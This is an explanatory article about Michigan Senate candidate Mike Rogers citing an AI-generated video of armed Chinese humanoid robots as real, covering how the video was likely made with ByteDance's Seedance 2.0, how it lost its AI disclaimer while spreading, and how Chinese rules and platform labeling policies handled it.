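# Mike Rogers and the AI-generated video of Chinese robot soldiers

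## What Rogers said and how it became public

Mike Rogers, a former Republican congressman, was running for the US Senate in Michigan when he spoke to a group of college students on 17 March 2026. He mocked people who spread fear about artificial intelligence (AI), and seconds later said that a video of Chinese robot soldiers had scared him. The video was AI-generated, as fact-checkers in India and Germany had reported in February. The remarks stayed out of the news until 18 June 2026, when Heartland Signal published *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears*, a story by Rich Eberwein that drew on audio of the event.

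The video is about 48 seconds long. *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026), an article for the German public broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), describes a dozen humanoid robots in front of snow-covered mountains. They carry machine guns, run across a firing range, kneel to shoot, change magazines and go through an obstacle course. A Chinese flag flies in the background.

### The remarks at Oakland University

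The College Republicans, a student club at Oakland University in Michigan, hosted the event. The audience was probably friendly to Rogers, since the club's public relations chair, Caterina DiCosmo, is among the students who praise him in the Rogers for Senate press release *ROGERS ANNOUNCES "STUDENTS FOR MIKE" COALITION*.

Rogers brought up AI by telling the students that he was in a company "that uses A.I." He said he was sure people were terrifying them with the idea that AI would kill them, take their jobs and stuff them in a trunk, and he called this "fearmongering". Eberwein presented the passage as a joke, and the remark about the trunk strongly supports that reading. Rogers did not name the company in the words Eberwein quoted.

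Rogers then asked whether the students had seen a video of Chinese soldiers. He said these were "completely autonomous soldiers", meaning machines that act without a human at the controls. He said they wore armor and were doing pretty well at a "combat lane run", a drill in which soldiers follow a set course and deal with the targets and obstacles on it. He found this a little terrifying. He said soldiers, among whom he counted himself, would begin by taking out the robots' legs, and then added, "what scared me is how advanced they were".

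Heartland Signal wrote that Rogers changed the subject between the joke and the video, but he barely changed it. A robot soldier that acts on its own is a form of killer AI, the first item on the list he had just mocked. Rogers may have been distinguishing the AI that students will meet at work, which he thought harmless, from AI in the hands of a foreign army, and those views are consistent. Even so, he was wrong to present the video as a sign of what the Chinese military can do, because it was AI-generated.

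Rogers did not name the video or say where he had seen it, so it is not entirely certain which one he meant. Steinwehr also examined a second AI-generated video from the same weeks, in which humanoid robots fight among ruined houses alongside four-legged robots and drones. Rogers mentioned neither the four-legged robots nor the drones, and a "combat lane run" fits the firing range and its obstacle course better than the ruins. Heartland Signal also identified the video as the one on the snowy range. Rogers would have made the same mistake with either video, since the same user had posted both on a Chinese video site with a note that they were made with AI.

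### Rogers before the 2026 campaign

Rogers was an FBI agent before he went into politics. He served in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2015 and became chairman of its Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, in 2011. In 2012, he warned that the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE threatened national security, according to *The Global Tech War, Cybersecurity & AI*, the page for a Some Future Day podcast interview with him. After leaving Congress, he spent years advising and investing in cybersecurity and technology companies. He was also a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where his specialties included intelligence.

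Rogers first ran for the Senate in 2024 and narrowly lost to the Democrat Elissa Slotkin. He then ran for Michigan's other seat, which Gary Peters, also a Democrat, was giving up. In that second campaign, Rogers emphasized his record in security and technology, which made his remark about a fake video a much bigger story.

Some reports gave Rogers the wrong title. Raw Story's *'Scared me'*, a short article that followed Heartland Signal's, called him "Rep. Mike Rogers (R-MI)", though he had left the House eleven years earlier. The Mike Rogers who was in the House in 2026 represents Alabama.

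### AI-generated video and deepfakes

An AI-generated video is produced by a trained model, called a video generator, rather than recorded by a camera. The model has learned how things look and move from a large stock of existing footage. A user gives it a written description, pictures, sound or other video, and it computes new frames to match. The events, people and objects in the video need not be real.

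The word "deepfake" is most useful for AI-made media that show a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they never did or said, though people often use it for any AI-generated video. American campaigns have produced clear cases. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* describes a video released by the campaign in which Ossoff, a Democratic senator, appears to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) mentions a widely shared AI image of Rogers that made him look more muscular than he is.

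The robot video shows no particular person, so it is not a deepfake in the narrow sense. It is closer to the AI-generated clips that PolitiFact examined during the Iran war, in which fictional American service members speak to the camera. The robots copy the look of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, but the video misrepresents what the machine was doing.

The target of a deepfake can deny it, and reporters can compare the video with the target's schedule or with other footage of the same speech. The robot video had no such target. The closest was Unitree, which had not answered Steinwehr's questions when DW published, so the fact-checkers had to rely on the images and the trail of uploads.

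Axios reported that Michigan requires disclosure when a campaign ad uses AI or "materially deceptive media". That rule covers what candidates and their opponents put in their ads, but the robot video was not a campaign ad, and its makers had no evident interest in Michigan. Rogers was a viewer of the AI-generated video before he passed any of it on.

### Where the recording came from

Heartland Signal said that it had "obtained" the audio but did not say from whom or who recorded it. A student could have recorded it on a phone, or a rival campaign or party could have sent a tracker, a person whose job is to record a candidate. Trackers are common in Senate races, but no evidence connects this recording to one.

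Only an excerpt of the event appears to be public. MEXC's *'Scared me'* (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange's copy of the Raw Story article, preserves the title of the accompanying audio file. The title begins with the date of the event, names Rogers and the College Republicans, and ends "Discussion About AI and a Chinese Robot Army". The file was most likely cut to that one topic, so a listener cannot tell how Rogers came to discuss AI or whether a student questioned him about the video afterwards. If he qualified his remarks later, no published account includes it.

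Heartland Signal is an openly progressive digital newsroom attached to WCPT 820, a Chicago radio station that broadcasts progressive talk shows. An older version of Heartland Signal's *About Us* stated that its staff report "through a progressive lens" while relying only on facts, and listed an executive editor who had worked in Democratic politics since 2008. The outlet had already published audio, obtained in September 2025, of Rogers at a town hall making light of complaints about the price of coffee. The Michigan Democratic Party's press release *AUDIO* (2025) repeated that story and noted that Rogers had not responded to a request for comment.

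There is decent evidence that the clip is genuine, although an outlet with these sympathies has a reason to choose the most embarrassing minute of a long event. Raw Story printed a transcription that differs slightly from Heartland Signal's. It adds the words "I looked at it" and a stumble where Rogers repeats "as", and it omits the end of the sentence about fearmongering. Somebody at Raw Story seems to have transcribed the audio themselves, and the two versions agree on everything of substance. That agreement supports the accuracy of the transcription, but it cannot show that nobody edited the file, and neither outlet described a forensic test of it.

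Rogers's own account would be the most direct test of whether the recording is authentic, but his campaign did not immediately respond to Heartland Signal's request for comment, and neither that story nor Raw Story's contains a denial. The silence is weak evidence, because campaigns often ignore unfriendly outlets. Still, if the recording were fabricated, Rogers would have had good reason to say so, particularly in a year when fake audio and video were an issue in Michigan politics.

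### The LinkedIn repost

Rogers also reposted the robot video on his LinkedIn page. Heartland Signal dated the repost only to March. It did not quote a caption or say whether Rogers later corrected or removed the post. Raw Story added that the repost came after DW's fact-check, which was published on 22 February. Heartland Signal wrote that he reposted the video "a month after" the fact-check, which taken strictly would mean about 22 March, a few days after he spoke to the students. The phrase is probably too loose to support so exact a date, and he may equally have reposted the video before he spoke to them.

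The missing caption leaves some doubt about whether Rogers reposted the video to endorse it or to warn against it. Heartland Signal wrote that he had "amplified" the fake. Given what he was telling students in the same month, he was much more likely endorsing it.

The repost probably deserved more than the two sentences it got in the original story. Rogers shared the video on his own page, so the evidence for the repost does not depend on a recording from an unnamed source. The repost also makes his remarks harder to excuse as a slip in front of a crowd, since sharing a video is a separate decision and leaves time to look at the replies or run a search.

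### Timeline

The video appeared when real Chinese robots were in the news. Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts and acrobatics at the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year show on Chinese state television, on 16 February 2026, according to Fact Crescendo's *Viral Video of Chinese "Robot Soldier" is AI-Generated, Not Real Military Footage*. The robot video went up on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, the next day. In *AI Video Shared As Chinese Robots Being Trained For War*, written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Das (2026) traced the video to that upload and found a disclaimer there, in red text, that the scenes were fictional and AI-generated.

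| Date (2026) | Event | Days from Rogers's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Unitree robots perform at the Spring Festival Gala | 29 before |
| 17 February | A user uploads the robot video to Bilibili with an AI disclaimer | 28 before |
| 19 February | BOOM publishes its fact-check | 26 before |
| 22 February | DW publishes its fact-check | 23 before |
| March, day unknown | Rogers reposts the video on LinkedIn | unknown |
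| 17 March | Rogers speaks at Oakland University | 0 |
| 18 June | Heartland Signal publishes the remarks | 93 after |

The first fact-check came out two days after the video was uploaded, and DW's had been available for 23 days when Rogers spoke. Both were in English and free to read. Rogers may not have seen either, and corrections often reach fewer people than the claims they correct. But anyone preparing to cite the video to an audience in mid-March could have learned in a few minutes that it was AI-generated.

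A House subcommittee in Washington had scheduled a hearing for ten o'clock on the morning of the talk, on the security risks of Chinese AI and robotics, with Unitree in its title (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics*, 2026). The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026) reports that Max Fenkell of Scale AI, an American AI company, testified there about the robots' backflips and trampoline jumps at the gala. Fenkell cited this real performance by Unitree's robots as a reason for concern on the same day that Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, cited an invented one. Rogers did not mention the hearing in the remarks that Heartland Signal published, and he may not have known about it.

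Heartland Signal published the story 93 days after the talk and 47 days before Michigan's primary election. It did not say when it received the audio, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Its source may have held on to the recording through the spring, or the newsroom may have had it for some time and chosen when to publish.

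## How the robot video was made

The February fact-checks contain no interview with whoever made the robot video, so the tools used to make it have to be inferred. The most likely is Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

### The evidence for Seedance 2.0

The attribution of the robot video to the generator Seedance 2.0 rests on a single result. Das reported results from three programs that estimate whether footage is AI-generated. All three flagged the video, but only Hive AI's identified a probable generator. Steinwehr named no generator.

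A detector of this type looks for statistical traces that a particular generator leaves in its images. It can identify the wrong generator if two generators leave similar traces, or if its developers never trained it on the right one. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026, and Das's article came out on February 19, so Hive AI had two or three weeks at most to collect examples of its output.

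A clip that may be a different video offers some further support. Fact Crescendo examined footage of a single humanoid robot firing a rifle and found on-screen text naming Seedance 2.0. In the caption, the uploader wrote that these were the images people imagined after watching the Spring Festival Gala, asked viewers to ignore the bullet's trajectory, and mentioned running out of quota. Das and Steinwehr both describe a group of robots, and neither reports such a watermark on the robot video. The clip still shows that somebody was using Seedance 2.0 to generate footage of Unitree robots with guns soon after the gala.

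The time and place of the video's release also fit Seedance 2.0. According to TechSpot, ByteDance first offered the model in China, to users of its video-editing app Jianying. The robot video appeared on a Chinese platform within days. Its maker therefore probably used Seedance 2.0, but could have used another recent generator or combined several.

Who made the video is even less certain. The Quint, an Indian news site, traced a clip of robots supposedly preparing for war to an Instagram page whose description reads "AI Filmmaker + VFX". That may have been a different clip, and The Quint did not name an AI video generator.

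### How a video generator works

ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, size, training data or training methods, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. ByteDance's research team described earlier versions in two papers, *Seedance 1.0* (2025) and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). The explanation below relies on those papers, and Seedance 2.0 may differ from those versions in any detail.

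The process starts with compression, because raw video contains too many numbers to work on directly. A trained network called an encoder turns the video into a much smaller set of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into frames. In Seedance 1.0, each block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels becomes 48 numbers. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the block originally held 4 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, 64 times as many. Some detail is permanently lost, and *Seedance 1.0* notes that the quality of the reconstruction limits how realistic and sharp the final video can be.

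The main network then learns to turn noise into compressed video. During training, the developers take a real video with a written description, compress it, and mix it with random noise. The network has to work out the direction that leads from the video to the noise. The usual name for this method is flow matching, and its objective is:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon,t}\left\|\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x)\,\right\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\varepsilon$$

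- $x$ is a real training video in compressed form.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise of the same size.
- $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise is in the mixture. At 0 there is only video, and at 1 only noise.
- $x_t$ is the mixture itself.
- $c$ is the condition, such as the written description.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for the millions or billions of adjustable values inside the network.
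- $\varepsilon-x$ is the correct answer, the straight line from the video to the noise.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many videos, noise samples and values of $t$, and the double bars with the small 2 give the squared size of the error.
- $L$ is the resulting average error, which training makes as small as possible.

*ReflexFlow* (2025), a paper on flow matching, gives this formula without the condition. *Better Source, Better Flow* (2026) explains that the conditional version just adds $c$ as an input to the network.

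Suppose a video were a single number, with a real value of 10, noise of 2 and $t$ of 0.5. The mixture is 6, and the correct answer is 2 − 10 = −8. Subtracting half of −8 from the mixture gives 6 + 4 = 10, the original value.

To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts a direction toward the noise, the program takes a small step the opposite way, and they repeat this until $t$ reaches 0. One big step would not work because the same noisy mixture could have come from many different videos. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) points out that the network therefore learns the average direction over all of them. That average is vague at first, but as the noise clears, fewer videos remain possible and the direction becomes more specific, so the path from noise to video is usually curved.

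The prompt influences every step of generation. In Seedance 1.0, a language model first expands the user's prompt into a long description of actions, camera movements and appearance, like the descriptions in the training data. The main network is a transformer, a design in which each part of the input can draw on information from other parts. Some of its layers relate the parts of a single frame to one another and to the text, and others relate frames across time. A user can also supply a picture as the first frame, and the network generates the frames that follow.

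Seedance 1.0 first makes a 480p video. Another network sharpens it to 720p or 1080p, and the decoder produces the frames. ByteDance also trained the model to use far fewer steps than it originally needed. With that and other improvements, the model generated a five-second 1080p clip in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip.

*Seedance 1.5 pro* added sound. Its network has one branch for pictures and one for audio. A shared module passes information between them while the pictures and audio are still forming, so that a bang can coincide with the flash that causes it. Xia attributed the same two-branch design to Seedance 2.0 in *列国鉴丨记者观察:中国AI视频生成模型震动好莱坞*, a March 2026 report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. ByteDance's own report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), refers only to a "unified" architecture for audio and video. The company's launch post also calls the architecture "sparse", which often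 means that only part of a network is active at a time.

Pika's *Seedance 2.5*, a vendor's page for the successor model, gives a billing formula in which one token equals 1,024 pixels, counted across all frames. Seedance 1.0 compresses video in blocks of the same size (4 × 16 × 16). ByteDance may well have kept this compression across versions, although the billing unit could have remained after the design changed.

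### What Seedance 2.0 could do

Seedance 2.0 accepts text, images, video and audio, which a user can combine. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), dated 12 February, lists limits of nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The output is a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at 480p or 720p, and it can contain several camera shots.

Someone who wanted a video of armed G1 robots could have uploaded photographs of the real robot and described a firing range. ByteDance requires identity checks or legal authorization before a user can base a video on a real person's portrait, but this rule doesn't apply to robots, which have no portrait rights.

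The maker may also have started from real footage. The best-known early Seedance 2.0 clip shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Kotaku reported that a skeptic named Peterson had found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. Peterson concluded that the clip's creator had probably given the model such footage from several angles as well as a two-line prompt. The robot video's maker could have used film of human soldiers on a range in the same way, but neither Das nor Steinwehr reported finding any.

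ByteDance had evaluators rate the motion in videos from Seedance 2.0 and its rivals on a scale from 1 to 5. The table includes separate scores for groups moving together, the category closest to a dozen robots doing a drill.

| Model | Motion, from text | Group motion, from text | Motion, from an image | Group motion, from an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 3.75 | 3.29 | 3.35 | 3.00 |
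| Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 3.10 | 3.29 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Kling 2.6 (Kuaishou) | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 2.38 |
| Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.69 | 2.57 | not rated | not rated |
| Seedance 1.5 (ByteDance) | 2.39 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.50 |

Seedance 2.0 clearly led overall, but it only tied with Kling 3.0 on group motion when given a text prompt. The tie is one reason not to treat the robot video's quality as proof that Seedance made it.

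The company produced these scores for its own product on its own test, but outside evidence also favors Seedance 2.0. On Arena, a site where people choose between two videos without knowing which models made them, it led Veo 3.1 by 79 points in April 2026. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 soon came within 16 points of Seedance 2.0.

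ByteDance's paper *Seedance 2.0* lists the model's weaknesses, including slight deformations, implausible motion in unusual situations, visual noise and distorted sound. It also says the model has trouble keeping several subjects consistent and reproducing text accurately. Evaluators gave 98% of its text-prompted videos at least a 3 for motion, but only 10% got a 5.

### Length and cost

The robot video is 48 seconds long, and a Seedance 2.0 clip can be at most 15 seconds, so the maker needed at least four generations. Das gives the length as 49 seconds, which would also require at least four. The real number was probably higher, since people who use these tools tend to discard many attempts.

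The simplest way to combine the clips is to cut from one to the next. Each part of the robots' drill can be its own shot. Jianying is a video editor, so a user could have generated and joined the clips in the same app.

Seedance 2.0 can also extend an existing video, but this was its weakest result among the tasks that started from reference material. It scored 1.93 out of 3 for following instructions, compared with 2.78 for Veo 3.1. It scored higher, at 2.88, when continuing a story into new shots, although colors shifted and subjects sometimes went missing or appeared twice.

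The video almost certainly cost little to make. TechNode (2026) reported on 5 March that ByteDance's cloud service charged about 1 yuan, or $0.14, per second of video. At that rate, 48 seconds would cost $6.72, and four full 15-second clips would cost $8.40. If the maker had kept only one attempt in five, the four clips would have cost $42.

This is an illustration, not a record of what anyone paid. The price came out more than two weeks after the upload. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that direct access through the cloud service was still limited to ByteDance and some invited companies, so an ordinary user would have used an app with its own quota. The newsletter article mentions a third-party provider that charged $0.30 per second, which would bring the four clips to $18.

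Making such a video has since become easier. Pika's page advertises that Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of footage in one pass, so two passes would now cover the whole video.

### Why objects vanish and merge

Steinwehr found a magazine that disappears, a hand that merges with a radio, and lettering that comes and goes on a robot's chest. These visible errors, called artifacts, result from how the generator works.

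In a video game, a rifle's magazine is an item in the program's memory that stays attached until a line of code removes it. A collision rule stops soldiers from walking through sandbags. The published Seedance designs contain no list of objects and no rules like these. The network has learned how scenes with rifles usually look and change, and it produces numbers that fit those patterns. The magazine usually stays attached because it did in the training videos, but nothing guarantees that it will.

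The training formula also gives small objects little weight because it averages the error over the whole video. An object of 40 by 20 pixels covers less than 0.1% of a 720p frame, so the error hardly changes if the network gets the snow, the mountains and the running robots right but loses a rifle's magazine. Viewers who know rifles would consider that mistake much more serious. ByteDance tries to correct for this with later training on human preferences, including a separate score for motion that penalizes artifacts.

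Merged objects probably come more from the way the network averages directions. While the picture is still mostly noise, a dark patch beside a hand could become a radio or part of a glove, and the network's prediction is a compromise between the two. In theory, a perfect network taking tiny steps would still produce one or the other. But real networks are imperfect and commercial ones take few steps, so the finished frame can still be partly a blend. The two cars that Steinwehr found fused together in the background look like the same kind of failure.

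Compression also distorts lettering. A name on a robot's chest may be only a few blocks wide, and each block has just 48 numbers to describe the letters, the surface beneath them and their movement over four frames. An error too small to notice in a snowdrift can make a letter unreadable or turn it into a different one. Joining clips makes the problem worse because the model redraws the name for each new clip. A reference photograph helps, but it does not determine the exact shape of every stroke.

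A gunshot should eject a shell casing, but Das and Steinwehr both reported shots that did not. ByteDance's evaluators rated Seedance 2.0 at 3.46 for physical feedback (how things react to forces), up from 1.69 for the previous version but below its overall motion score of 3.75. ByteDance has not said that it added explicit rules for objects, so most of the improvement probably came from better training and a better network. Later models will probably make fewer of these errors, even if none of them tracks the rounds left in a gun's magazine.

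## How the video spread without its AI label

The robot video lost its AI disclaimer as it spread from Bilibili to other platforms. The original uploader, whom Das identified as a user called "oukanghong", had named the Unitree G1 in the post of 17 February. The copies that spread abroad were captioned as a real test or exercise.

### From Bilibili to X

Within five days, two posts on X had brought the video about 1.9 million views. The larger, with more than 1.5 million, called it a "Unitree Robotics robot shooting test". The other, with 375,000, claimed that China had released footage of drills with "Terminator-like robots". Steinwehr, who recorded these figures, found similar claims in Arabic, French, Georgian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Total views were certainly higher, since these were only two of many posts, but the number of people who saw the video is unknown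 because one person may have viewed it several times.

Another post claimed that China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers and that they would reduce its human losses in a war over Taiwan in 2027. The video shows only a dozen robots, and Fact Crescendo found no statement from the Chinese government or military confirming that humanoid combat units exist.

Some captions were more careful. Das quoted one user who wrote that footage of a Unitree robot in a shooting test "is circulating" and worried about wars without human soldiers. According to Steinwehr, some users suggested that the video could be AI-generated but kept posting it with the false claims. Such hedges protect the person posting more than they help readers, who still come away thinking the test was real.

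Nobody has published the full route from Bilibili to X. Steinwehr found a sharper and slightly shorter copy on YouTube, so the video was on at least three platforms by 22 February. Whoever first copied the video from Bilibili may have read the disclaimer and left it out, or may not have understood it, since it was presumably in Chinese. People who shared the video later probably never saw the disclaimer.

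Other Chinese AI videos also spread without their labels that month. *False* (2026), an article by the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab, covers a ten-second clip of an SUV bursting into flames beside a ring of firecrackers. The clip's creator had labeled it as synthetic on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but it collected thousands of likes and shares on X and Instagram. The clip of a single armed robot that Fact Crescendo examined was also first posted with a caption naming its generator. In all of these cases, the original post disclosed the use of AI, and the reposts introduced the false claim.

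### The imitation of a state television report

On Bilibili, the same user described the second video, which is set among ruined houses, as an "AI-generated" tactical assault exercise by a squad of Unitree robots, for entertainment only. Before it spread on other networks, an unknown person added a logo and text to make it look like a report by CCTV Military, a Chinese state television channel.

The imitation was poor. Steinwehr noticed that the logo was missing some of its characters. The text along the bottom began plausibly, with an "expert analysis" of new high-tech companions for soldiers, but then turned into a jumble of keywords. Most viewers outside China would not have been able to read it, though, and the red-and-white news banner would still have looked official to them.

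One X post with the altered video drew more than 680,000 views in less than a day. The user captioned it "ITS REAL!!!" and said the robots' weapon was the Type 191 rifle. A French-speaking Facebook user shared both videos together and insisted they were not AI. Users also shared the second video in Spanish, Arabic, Turkish and Korean without mentioning AI.

A television channel's logo, unlike the loss of a disclaimer, can't be added by accident, so this alteration is the best evidence in the episode that someone meant to deceive, although it could have begun as a joke. It concerns only the second video, and no fact-checker reported a similar change to the robot video.

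The altered video still had a Bilibili watermark, which Steinwehr used to trace it to the uploader. The watermark identifies the platform but doesn't show whether the footage is real, so a viewer who noticed it would have had to find the original page to learn that AI was used.

### How copies lose their labels

When a notice is in the text of a post, downloading the video copies only the pictures and sound, so a reposter can drop the notice without meaning to. The robot video most likely lost its label this way, but this is uncertain because Das described the red disclaimer as part of the upload without saying whether it appeared in the frames. If it did, someone must have cut it out or covered it.

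A visible mark in the picture stays in copies of the video, but it is easy to remove. Cropping removes a mark in the corner, and a new caption or logo can cover one. Trimming the start removes a label that appears only in the opening seconds.

Other labels are in the file's metadata, information stored alongside the pictures and sound. The best known are Content Credentials, a format developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes a file writes a record of its origin and signs it cryptographically, so a later check can show whether anyone has altered the record or the picture. People can still remove the record, and the file then looks the same as one that never had one.

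Platforms usually convert an uploaded video into their own sizes and formats (re-encoding), which removes the metadata unless the platform deliberately carries it over. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata, as did cropping the video. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* had described Content Credentials as staying on content after a download. That can be true if the download delivers the original file, but it is unsafe to rely on.

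An embedded watermark is harder to lose. The generator changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see but recognizable to matching software. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta's version, Content Seal, is meant to identify images even after someone crops, resizes or screenshots them, and that Meta planned to extend it to video. However, a watermark is of no use on a site that doesn't run the right detector, even if the site checks for other companies' watermarks.

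C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes "Durable Content Credentials", which use a watermark and a fingerprint to help a checker find a video's signed record after its metadata is gone. The watermark can carry a number that identifies the record. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the pictures, which can be matched against a database. Both methods work only if the maker's software registered the video, and no fact-checker reported finding Content Credentials or a hidden watermark in the robot video.

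### China's labeling rules

China had required AI labels for more than five months when the robot video appeared. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The standard sets out the labeling method, according to Inside Privacy (2025). The Measures cover explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data in the file.

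A company that offers a video generator must put a conspicuous label on the opening screen or around the player. Downloaded files must contain a visible label too. The company must also add metadata with its name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms have to check uploads for this metadata, and the warning they show depends on the result:

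- If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform must say so.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the use of AI, the platform must say that the video might be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it must call the video suspected AI content.

Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label. On the available evidence, the Bilibili user followed these rules. The person who made the second video look like state television probably broke them, if that person was in China.

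A large exception lets a company supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one, the service agreement explains the user's duties, and the company keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The robot video's maker could therefore have legally obtained footage without a visible label. The exception does not cover metadata, so clips from a Chinese generator should still have had an implicit label when the maker downloaded them. That label may have been lost when several clips were joined.

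The rules also have little force abroad. X, which the Chinese government blocks on the mainland, does not follow Beijing's orders to check files for the labels China requires, and people who repost the video in Europe or India face no penalty from Chinese regulators. The Measures worked about as intended on Bilibili, but the false captions appeared where the Measures did not apply.

### The policies of X and LinkedIn

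X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans media shared with misleading context about its source or authenticity, and the caption "Unitree Robotics robot shooting test" is a good example. But the ban applies only if the post could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. X also says it may not act when it cannot reliably tell whether media are misleading. Under its general rules, X "may" label synthetic media but does not commit to doing so.

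Until March 2026, X did not require users to disclose AI-generated content, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. X put watermarks on images and videos from its own chatbot, Grok, and was testing a switch that would let users mark any post as synthetic. On 3 March, during the war with Iran, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who posted an AI-generated video "of an armed conflict" without disclosure would lose their share of X's creator payments for 90 days, according to exchange4media's *X to suspend creator revenue sharing for posting undisclosed AI war videos*.

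That came two weeks after the robot video and probably would not have stopped it. Accounts outside the payment program had no payments to lose. A drill on a firing range is also hard to describe as an armed conflict, and even the video among the ruins was presented as an exercise.

LinkedIn, where Rogers reposted the video in March, relied on Content Credentials. LinkedIn's *Report September 2025* (2025), submitted under the European Union's code on disinformation, explains that a "Cr" icon appears on images and videos that contain C2PA metadata. Clicking the icon shows where the file came from and whether AI created or edited it. A file without that metadata gets no icon, so this system would almost certainly have missed a stripped copy of the robot video.

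LinkedIn might also have missed an untouched copy of the video. The Chinese Measures require metadata but do not mention C2PA, and it is unclear whether the generator that made the robot video added Content Credentials as well as the Chinese label. When LinkedIn introduced the Content Credentials icons in 2024, it said in a statement quoted by MediaPost that it was "not yet possible to identify and label all AI-generated content".

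LinkedIn's conduct rules were not much better suited to the case. The rule on synthetic media covers deepfakes of people but not of robots. A broader rule forbids all false or misleading content, and LinkedIn removed 12,581 items of misinformation in the EU in the first half of 2025. But it removes only claims that are demonstrably false or substantially misleading and also likely to cause harm, and it leaves posts up in unclear cases. Naidu (2025), in *LinkedIn now allows violating content if it is educational or newsworthy*, noted a further exception from November 2025, which can cover statements by public officials. Rogers held no office at the time, so he probably would not have qualified.

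### How often platforms label AI content

Two audits tested whether platforms apply the labels they have promised. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published the first in October 2025. It made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or 33%. TikTok labeled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

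Indicator published the second audit on 18 March 2026, the day after Rogers spoke at Oakland University. The audit used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, then found much of the reason for the results. Meta's generator used a metadata tag for AI content that the IPTC maintains, instead of Content Credentials.

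| Platform | AI content labeled, March 2026 | What IPTC found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Reads C2PA but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Reads both, but missed Google's more complex C2PA records |
| YouTube | about 50% | Labeled everything from OpenAI, missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | about 33% | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Reads the IPTC tag but not C2PA |

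LinkedIn scored 67% because it labeled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, so whether it labeled a file depended on the format of the metadata. All platforms except Instagram had improved since October.

Even so, the audits probably overstate how well the system would handle a video like this one. Indicator itself posted the files it tested, which came from three large American companies that take part in labeling. The robot video very likely came from a Chinese generator and had already been shared by other people. Neither audit included X, where the video had its largest recorded audience.

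The videos also appeared on Facebook, which the audits did not cover either. In May, Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined how Meta labels AI video. It found that a label depended on the user disclosing the use of AI or on somebody referring the case to Meta's policy team, and called these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content.

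### Why the fact-checks did not catch up

When labels fail, a platform can only correct misleading posts after they are published. X does this mostly through Community Notes, where volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and others rate them. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Neither Das nor Steinwehr reported whether the robot video received a note.

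Most proposed Community Notes never appear publicly. Fortune (2025) reported on an analysis of 1.76 million notes that found more than 90% had not been shown publicly. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note rated helpful.

AI-generated videos do somewhat better, but they are also more likely to go viral. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts concerning misleading images and videos on X. They counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral posts as among all video posts in the collection. Viewers tended to like them without replying or reposting much.

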